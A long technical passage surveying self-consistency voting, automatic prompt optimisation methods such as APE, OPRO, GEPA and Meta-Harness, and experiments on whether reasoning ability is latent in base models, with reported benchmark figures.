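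Using the model's own probabilities to choose among solutions did not improve on voting. Picking the single most probable sample gave a much smaller gain. The researchers then tried weighting each of PaLM's votes by the probability of the whole solution, which scored 59.9% on GSM8K, only three points above greedy decoding. This probability shrinks with every extra token, so short solutions dominate. The weighting also counts probability twice, because likely solutions already appear more often among the samples. After the researchers adjusted for length, weighting scored 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote's 74.4%. PaLM assigned nearly equal adjusted probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

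### An old idea applied to one model

The Marquis de Condorcet published the arithmetic of majorities in 1785 as an argument about juries. Machine learning engineers had long trained several models and combined their outputs as an "ensemble". Wang and colleagues described their method as a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from one model.

Unlike the AI Dungeon players, the researchers had a reason to expect a gain before they looked for one. Their reason concerned errors in general and required no knowledge of layers or weights. This is a good example of understanding coming first if understanding means knowing a rule that carries over to new cases, though the researchers had no mechanistic understanding of the gain.

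The rule did not give the size of the gain, because that depends on how widely a model's wrong answers scatter, which researchers had to measure. The researchers were also surprised that voting helped larger models more than small ones. This is less surprising in hindsight, because voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and that will rarely happen with a model that is right 4% of the time.

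### Shared errors and falling scores

Independent samples can share an error because they come from the same weights and the same question. If a model usually misreads a question the same way, drawing more samples makes the resulting wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Chen and colleagues worked out how voting affects the score on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single sample scores 62.5%, and a majority vote over three samples scores 64.6%. By then the easy questions are nearly all right, so adding samples mostly lowers accuracy on the hard ones. The score falls to about 55% with 41 samples and approaches 50% as the number grows.

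They found the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to check, as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. On one question the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would always get it wrong. They also fitted a formula to the scores at six sample sizes, from 2 to 100, and it predicted the scores at other sizes well, so a developer can estimate from a small trial how many samples to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but this is true only of questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

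Voting can raise a model's average score even when it makes the model less likely to answer most questions correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average scores still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 70 points. Voting should do badly under these conditions, since both models started close to the 25% that guessing would give.

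Shared errors also make agreement a poor guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues had found that answers on GSM8K were more likely to be right when more samples agreed, and they suggested using agreement to tell when a model is unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a looser link on harder tests, where the correlation between agreement and correctness never exceeded 0.6 in twelve combinations of model and test. On the test where GPT-4.1 did worst, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Some agreement on multiple-choice tests has little to do with the question, because a model can favour the same position in the list of options.

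### Cost

Each extra sample takes more compute, but the benefit levels off long before forty samples. Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten, which captured most of the gain in their tests. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), plain voting over solutions from four models scored 67.4% with four solutions per question and 68.9% with twelve.

Voting uses more tokens with reasoning models, whose chains of thought run to thousands of tokens. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest of 30 problems. They generated 511 extra solutions per problem, which took 100 million extra tokens in total. The gain was about four problems, or roughly 25 million extra tokens for each additional problem solved.

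### Voting with reasoning models

Voting was designed for models whose answers often varied between samples, and reasoning models' answers vary less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on modern models the gains from voting level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. It recommends using voting only for problems that are hard for the model.

The gains can still be large on such problems. Fu and colleagues compared one answer with a plain vote over 512 solutions, and with a vote over only the tenth of those solutions in which the model was most confident near the end. HMMT 2025 is another contest of 30 problems.

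| Model | Contest | One answer | Plain vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Reasoning models differ from older ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell how reasoning itself affects voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing two Qwen3 models, each of which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-weight model matched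 rose from 38% to 51%. That should make voting worse, but the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, in both cases a quarter of the points still available. Voting seems to help reasoning models less mainly because they have less left to gain. The experiment used only eight samples and open models of up to 32 billion weights, so the largest systems may behave differently.

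### Weighting the votes

A plain vote gives a careful solution and a muddled one equal weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calculates how many samples a weighted vote might save. With 60% accuracy per sample, a plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than 10 would be enough if each correct answer counted double. The correct answers aren't known in advance, so the method has the model rate its confidence in each solution and uses the ratings as weights.

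Fu and colleagues measured confidence from the token probabilities. At each position, they averaged −log *P* over the few most likely tokens. When the model is sure of the next token, the alternatives have tiny probabilities, so the average is high. Weighting all 512 votes by each solution's mean confidence changed no score by more than half a point, much as Wang and colleagues had found with PaLM. The larger gains in the table came from discarding the least confident 90% of the solutions and measuring confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens of each. These gains were uneven, and GPT-OSS-120B lost four points on HMMT, which is about one problem. The researchers tried several confidence measures and cut-offs, and none was best in every case. Their method can also stop unpromising solutions early, which cut the number of tokens generated by up to 84.7%.

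Althoubi tested seven kinds of weighting on eight models and five test sets, for 280 combinations. None beat the plain vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, high confidence in the answer token went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on. He did not test discarding solutions, so his result doesn't contradict the gains Fu and colleagues report. New schemes continue to appear, such as the one in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which scores each solution by how the model's confidence changes over the course of the solution.

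Voting cannot choose an answer that none of the samples contains, however the votes are weighted. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 contest problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was somewhere among the samples 87.7% of the time (close to what researchers call pass@16). When the vote was wrong, even a perfect judge of the samples could have corrected it in only 43% of cases. Eight more solutions from the same model almost never overturned a wrong vote. Having the model write eight programs worked better. When at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the vote's, switching to it corrected 2.6 votes per hundred and spoiled none. Help from a stronger model improved some of the weaker models' votes, but never clearly beat using the stronger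 model alone.

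## Prompts found by automatic search

Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith, all written by people. Six months later, researchers in Toronto published a program that generates candidate prompts and can test hundreds of them.

Programs of this kind run a loop in which a language model proposes prompts, and software tries each one on a set of questions and counts the right answers. The software keeps the best prompts, and the language model varies them or writes new ones for the next round. The goal is to find the prompt *ρ* with the highest average of *f*(*ρ*, *Q*, *A*), where *f* is 1 if the model being tested gives the right answer *A* to question *Q* when prompted with *ρ*, and 0 otherwise.

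The loop needs a proposer, a scorer (usually questions with known answers), and a budget for running the model many times. It does not need access to the weights, and nobody has to explain why a prompt works, because the loop keeps the prompts that score best.

### Automatic Prompt Engineer

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* calls its method Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. For a task such as turning singular nouns into plurals, it works like this:

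1. Show a model five pairs of inputs and outputs, and ask what instruction could have produced them. Repeat until there are about 50 candidate instructions.
2. Try each candidate on a small batch of questions and count the right answers.
3. Drop the low scorers and test the rest on more questions, so that most of the computing goes to promising candidates.
4. If desired, have the model paraphrase the survivors, and score the paraphrases too.
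5. Return the instruction with the highest score.

The researchers tested this method on 24 short language tasks with text-davinci-002, the model Kojima and colleagues had used. The instructions found by the search scored an average of 0.810 over the middle half of the results, compared with 0.749 for human-written instructions. Paraphrasing added little, and the top instruction tended to stay the same from round to round. Most of the benefit came from writing many instructions at once and choosing well among them.

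To improve on "Let's think step by step", the team changed how they scored candidate phrases. They had the model generate solutions using that phrase and discarded those with wrong answers. Then they searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible. This produced the longer phrase about working things out "in a step by step way", which raised the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%, or about 30 more problems solved. The original, human-written phrase had added 30 percentage points on the same test. The search relied heavily on what people had already found, since the solutions came from Kojima and colleagues' phrase and the researchers had fixed the first word.

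Another of their experiments shows how much the search results depend on the scorer. The team searched for instructions that made a model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Some of the top-scoring instructions made the model reply "No comment", which is never false but doesn't help anyone who wanted an answer.

### OPRO and "Take a deep breath"

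In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) described OPRO ("optimization by prompting"), which gives the proposing model a record of earlier attempts and their scores. At each step, the model receives the 20 best instructions so far, in ascending order of score, along with three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The software samples eight replies at a temperature of 1, scores each on the same 3.5% of GSM8K's training problems (about 260), and updates the list. A full run of 200 steps can test 1,600 instructions, which requires over 400,000 model attempts at problems.

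In the best-known run, PaLM 2-L, a Google base model, solved the problems, and a version of it trained to follow instructions proposed the prompts. The run began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The winning prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared at step 107.

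The table gives PaLM 2-L's scores on the full GSM8K test set, in per cent.

| Phrase | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 34.0 |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … | APE | 58.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | People | 60.8 |
| Let's think step by step. | People | 71.8 |
| Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking … | GPT-4 | 74.5 |
| A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach … | GPT-3.5 | 78.5 |
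| Break this down. | PaLM 2-L | 79.9 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | PaLM 2-L, instruction-trained | 80.2 |

With the winning prompt, the model solved about 110 more problems than with "Let's think step by step". The prompt's mention of a deep breath may not explain the gain, since "Break this down." came within four problems of it without mentioning breathing. PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote "Break this down." for its own use.

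The meaning of a phrase was a poor guide to its score. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines it with the phrase that scored 71.8%, scored only 49.4%. Yang and colleagues had no theory that would have predicted this. They treated it as a source of noise in the search and as one reason to sample eight instructions at each step.

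Unlike APE, OPRO depended on working in rounds. When Yang and colleagues had the proposer write 50 instructions at once, none scored higher than the starting phrase. OPRO also did worse when they hid the scores from the proposer. Showing the proposer problems the model had got wrong instead of random ones made no difference, and they concluded that it could not infer the causes of the errors from these examples.

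The method also works less well when a weak model proposes the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) ran OPRO for 100 rounds with Gemini Pro and with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that OPRO's success depends strongly on the model, and that small models have trouble using a long history of attempts.

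### False winners

A search that tests many prompts will find some that do well by luck. Suppose 1,000 prompts are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and each is scored on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so most scores will fall between 61% and 79%. But the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 84% on average, which is about 14 points above that prompt's true accuracy.

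The remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out questions that were not used to choose it. On 1,000 such questions, the prompt that scored 85% will score about 70%, give or take a point or two. This works only if the held-out questions are not then used to choose between prompts. If a researcher tries fifty finalists on them and publishes the best, luck will inflate that prompt's score too.

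Testing each prompt on more questions also reduces the overestimate. With 10,000 questions each, the best of the 1,000 equally good prompts would appear to reach only about 71.5%. Scoring all the prompts on the same questions can also help, because an easy set then raises every prompt's score by a similar amount.

Real prompts differ in quality, so the top score usually reflects both luck and real improvement. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the error in the scores. The best of 1,000 prompts will then score about 91%. On average, half of its lead over the 70% average is real, so its true accuracy is about 80%.

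On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, Yang and colleagues' OPRO searches could use only about 50 questions per task, and the winning prompts often scored 5 to 20 points higher on those questions than on others. The GSM8K search used five times as many questions, and the score for "Let's do the math!" fell only from 78.2% in training to 76.3% on the test set. The published winners are the phrases with the highest test scores, so those scores also reflect a little luck. But with 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about one point, which is too small to explain a lead of eight points.

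On MultiArith, which played no part in the search, PaLM 2-L also scored higher with the deep-breath phrase (95.3%) than with "Let's think step by step" (85.7%). On AQuA's algebra problems, the scores were 54.3% and 44.9%.

### A Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi, of the software company VMware, tested whether encouraging remarks improve a model's arithmetic (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, 2024). They combined openings such as "You are highly intelligent" with endings such as "This will be fun!" to make 60 system messages, the standing text placed ahead of a user's question. They tried these with three open models on up to 100 GSM8K questions. They then had each model write its own system message using DSPy, a software library with an automatic prompt optimiser.

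One of the prompts that Llama 2 70B produced for itself was an instruction to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The model's answers were to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate", as in the television series *Star Trek*. Battle and Gollapudi wrote that expressing an affinity for Star Trek could apparently improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

Their figures only weakly support that reading. The Star Trek prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions that the optimiser used, but 52% (26 right) on 50 others. With no system message, the same model scored 60% (30 right) on those other questions. The model wrote out its steps in both cases. A difference of four questions could easily be chance, so the prompt may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped on new questions.

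Battle and Gollapudi judged prompts by their average score over both sets of questions. The Star Trek prompt averaged 59%, and the best of the 60 hand-written messages averaged 56%. Each average includes the questions on which that prompt had ranked first. The hand-written message ranked first of the 60 on the evaluation questions, with 68%, but scored 44% on the other set.

In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts", Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi could describe their results but not explain them. They suggested that Mistral 7B, their smallest model, struggled to improve its own prompt because of its limited capacity. They gave no reason for the Star Trek framing, and said they would have expected such prompts to fail. After comparing models, numbers of questions and ways of asking, they wrote that "the only real trend may be no trend". Because they used so few questions,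 much of the pattern they could not explain may have been noise.

### GEPA and written reflection

OPRO's proposer receives an instruction's score, such as 63%, but no information about what went wrong in the other 37% of cases. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer full records of the model's attempts. Their method works on systems that use several prompts in sequence. One such system answers questions that need facts from two documents. It runs a first search, summarises a result, and then uses a separate prompt to write a second search query. That prompt initially contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

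GEPA (for "Genetic-Pareto") improves such prompts as follows:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and one of its prompts to change.
2. Run the system on a small batch of training questions. Save the model's reasoning, its searches and their results, and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give this record to a language model and have it diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
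4. Run the same batch again. If the score has gone up, add the new version to the pool and score it on a separate set of questions that is used only for selection.
5. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average on the selection questions.

GEPA produced a page of advice for the second search. The first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, so the second should look for whatever is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. A person who had seen the same failures could have written this advice. It explains something about the task and how the system tends to behave, but it contains nothing about the network that follows it.

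If the software always changes the candidate prompt with the best average score, it can use its whole budget on small changes to a single idea. GEPA instead records which candidates do best on each selection question. Suppose prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets only question 4, and C gets 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A matches or beats it on every question. A leads on three questions and B on one, so the software picks A three times in four and B one time in four. B has the worst average of the three, but it stays in the pool because no other candidate gets question 4 right. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the software always changed the best candidate.

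Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. It used 24,000 rollouts, or scored attempts, on each task. The first column of scores is for the untuned system, again with Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
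| HotpotQA (facts from two documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details private) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tests, and by 6 points on average across all six. The claim that it needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's on average. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used to score candidate prompts, and the proposer learned only from the training rollouts.

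The comparison favours prompts because GRPO had a small budget of 24,000 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands. On HotpotQA, GRPO barely changed the score, and a longer run might have overtaken GEPA, as the 24,000-rollout run did on AIME. The results show that, at budgets a small team could afford, revising prompts after reading failures can improve a system more per attempt than adjusting weights. The results come from GEPA's developers, who also settled some details by trial. An optional step that merges prompts from two candidates raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about a point and lowered Qwen's by more than two.

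They also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that made a model fail without changing the task. The most effective prompt added remarks about honey and the Nile to the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In this case they could explain the result. The distracting facts had made the model take a formatting rule literally, so most responses ended with the words "final answer", copied from the instructions, instead of the number. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model had become worse at mathematics.

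### Searching over whole harnesses

A prompt is one part of a harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, manages its context and carries out its actions. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) searched over all of that code. Claude Code, a programming tool, proposed new harnesses using the model Claude Opus 4.6. Each round, it could open the source code, scores and full records of every earlier candidate, and in the most demanding search it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

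One search was for a harness to help GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, sort texts into categories. The best harness got 48.6% right on the test questions, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier harness designed by people. Most of that lead came from one of the three datasets, where the task is to name the criminal charge that fits a set of facts. The new harness was 16 points ahead on that dataset and 9 points ahead at naming diseases from descriptions of symptoms, but 2 points behind on a chemistry dataset. Scores on the questions used in the search had reached 56.7%, and part of the drop to 48.6% is probably because the top search score was partly luck. On nine other datasets not used in the search, the new harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the earlier one.

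Lee and colleagues also varied the information given to the proposer. With only code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% on the search questions. Adding summaries of the failures gave 38.7%, and the raw records gave 56.7%. In another search, two early candidates did worse than the harness they started from. The proposer identified a prompt change they shared as the likely cause and separated it from the other edits. It then made a safer addition, which produced the best candidate of the run. People did not have to supply an explanation, but the search went better when the proposer had enough evidence to form one, though its explanation concerned code and behaviour rather than weights.

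That last search used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. With Opus 4.6 doing the tasks, the best harness completed 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness the search started from. This is the weakest result in the paper, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks and the gain is between one and two tasks. Lee and colleagues defend reusing the tasks as standard practice on a small and expensive test. They also checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but that check can't rule out that the gain was luck. Another hand-built harness has a reported score of 81.8%, though they could not reproduce it from the public code.

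Later papers address these weaknesses. *HarnessCompass* (2026) argues that earlier searches overfit the tasks they were run on, and reports better transfer to new ones. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that results are hard to compare because developers have tested their methods with different starting points, budgets and scoring rules. *HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges the search as a tree of code changes to make better use of a limited number of tests.

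In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model looks for patterns in its own failures and proposes small edits to its harness, without help from a stronger model. The software accepts an edit only after testing it for new failures. Of these methods, this is the closest to a system improving itself, though the model's weights stay fixed.

### Whether winning prompts carry over to other models

APE's phrase was an early sign that a prompt found on one model may not work as well on another. It beat "Let's think step by step" by about two points on text-davinci-002, the model it was found on. On PaLM 2-L, it scored 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step" and slightly lower than "Let's solve the problem". On text-bison, another Google model, it beat "Let's think step by step" by about one point.

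Two broader tests also give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of eleven models and tried it on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% relative to each model's usual prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used chess puzzles to test tuned prompts on models they weren't tuned for. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

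Agrawal and colleagues got much better results when they tuned prompts entirely on Qwen3-8B and then used them with GPT-4.1 Mini. The table compares the gains from these prompts with the gains from prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, both in points over GPT-4.1 Mini's starting score.

| Test | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Tuned on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| HoVer | 5.3 | 8.3 |
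| PUPA | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| IFBench | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 5.9 | 1.1 |

Most of the gain carried over on the tests where a prompt can supply facts about the task, such as what the second search should look for. Much less carried over in mathematics, where the task is already clear and the wording mainly affects how the model approaches it. That would explain why APE's phrase transferred poorly, since it contains no information about the problems. It would also fit Lee and colleagues' result on olympiad mathematics, where their search produced a harness that looks up similar solved problems and that helped four models not used in the search. This explanation fits the figures, but it is a guess because the table has only six tests.

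Other studies also found that a prompt usually works best on the model it was tuned for. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they made results worse. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moved prompts for questions about images from three older models to Qwen3.5-4B, where they averaged between 71.5% and 73.1%. Prompts tuned on Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0% with the same method and 70.3% with a rival method. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned a system for untangling mixed-up conversations on Qwen3.5-9B and moved it to Gemma 4. Versions with a rewritten task description mostly still beat the original prompt, but many versions with other rewritten parts did worse than it. A developer who changes models therefore has to test the old prompt again, and may have to repeat the search.

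## Tests of whether the ability was already in the weights

Huang and Chang concluded that prompting draws out a reasoning ability the model already has. But anyone can say that about any prompt that works, whether a person or a program wrote it, so the claim needs a test that it could fail. Researchers have run several such tests since 2024, using different definitions of a latent ability:

- A model has the ability if some short prompt brings it out.
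- A model has the ability if some sampling method brings it out, without a special prompt.
- A model has the ability if a little further training brings it out.

The same model can have an ability by one definition and lack it by another.

### Eliciting an answer and supplying it

A definition based on prompts must limit what the prompt may contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose such a limit in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it does so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the ability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

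A rough check is to compare the information in a prompt with the information in the extra answers the model gets right. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), so "Let's think step by step.", at about seven tokens, carries at most about 110 bits. With that phrase, text-davinci-002 solved a net 366 more problems on MultiArith. Even at 2 bits per answer, those answers contain over 700 bits, so the phrase could not have supplied them.

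A prompt can also supply a method, which takes up little space and works on every problem of its kind. Instructions for adding numbers in columns, for example, fit into a few sentences. Worked examples can also teach a method, as can the page of search advice that GEPA produced. "Let's think step by step" gives no method for any particular problem, so it is a clearer case of elicitation.

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because the prompt may be unclear or the temperature poorly chosen, and another prompt might work. In 2020, after some weeks of experiments with GPT-3, Gwern wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Gwern's example was a set of questions that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had put to GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, which used a version of the model with extra training on adventure stories. Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3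 the questions that version had failed, this time directly, and it solved half of them.

The maxim is a fair warning to critics, but it makes claims of latent ability very hard to refute, since a believer can blame any failure on the prompt. It is also too generous if a single right answer counts as proof, because that answer might be a guess. Gwern's own way of judging poems was more informative. He had to read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth showing, but only about five by GPT-3. Such rates can be compared between models without deciding whether each model has the ability.

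### Reasoning among the less likely first tokens

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for chains of thought in base models without prompting for them. They gave the model only the question, with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. They then generated ten answers, each starting with one of the ten most likely first tokens and continuing with greedy decoding.

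In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. PaLM 2-L's most likely first token led directly to the wrong answer, "$60.00". Starting from the tenth most likely token, "We", the model worked out that 16 glasses at full price cost $80, that the discount on eight of them is $16, and that Kylar pays $64.

Most of the ten answers were 60, so a vote would have failed. Wang and Zhou instead measured how sure the model was of the tokens in its final answer:

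Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. The correct solution scored 0.994, and the other answers printed in the paper scored 0.058 or less. The method, chain-of-thought decoding, returns the answer with the highest Δ, which included a chain of thought for 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. The table shows GSM8K scores in per cent.

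| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no exemplars | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Prompt and decoding method together | 48.4 | 87.0 |

(The last row adds up Δ over all the paths that reach the same answer.)

The decoding method produced about 70% of the prompt's gain on PaLM 2-L and a larger gain than the prompt on Mistral. It requires ten answers per question, while the prompt requires one, but it never uses the correct answer. Voting did much worse without a prompt because ordinary samples nearly always start by answering directly.

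The method worked less well as problems needed more steps. When PaLM 2-L had to say whether a coin was still heads up, its score rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct chains for one or two steps but struggled with three or more. They concluded that worked exemplars teach the model more on such artificial tasks. Those for one logic puzzle, for example, show the model that it should write down the current state after every step. The same model therefore has, by the sampling definition, a latent ability to solve many school word problems but hardly any to track a coin through several flips.

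### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Reinforcement learning makes base models much better at solving problems. Some researchers suspected that it mostly "sharpens" the base model by making already likely solutions more likely. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same effect without training.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the base model writes the whole text *x*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du sampled from this distribution instead:

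π(*x*) = *p*(*x*)^α / Σ *p*(*y*)^α

The sum runs over all possible texts *y*. At α = 4, the value they used, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A low temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with A, which has a probability of 40% and only one continuation, or with B, which has a probability of 60% and three continuations of 20% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks B 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. The sharpened distribution instead raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power. A then gets a weight of 0.4⁴ and B gets 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model picks A 84% of the time. Sharpening should therefore help when a first step looks promising but leads to no convincing solution.

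No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts. Their software extends the answer by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, it repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Pick a random position in the answer so far.
2. Have the model rewrite everything from there on.
3. Replace the old version *x* with the new version *x*′ with probability min(1, π(*x*′)*q*(*x*|*x*′) / π(*x*)*q*(*x*′|*x*)), where *q*(*x*′|*x*) is the chance of proposing *x*′ when the current version is *x*.

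The table shows the results for two base models, in per cent. The last column is for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
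| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Sharpening came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. But most of the gain came from the low temperature, which requires no extra computation. On MATH-500, it accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained. The remaining six points took almost nine times as many tokens as a single ordinary answer, and the table doesn't include a vote over nine low-temperature answers for comparison. Karan and Du's largest reported lead over reinforcement learning, 60 points on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, and the reinforcement learning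 lowered its HumanEval score from 21% to 13%.

Later work made the sampler faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports equal or better scores in 13 of 16 comparisons, at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model's predictions are uncertain, so their sampler rewrites mostly at those points.

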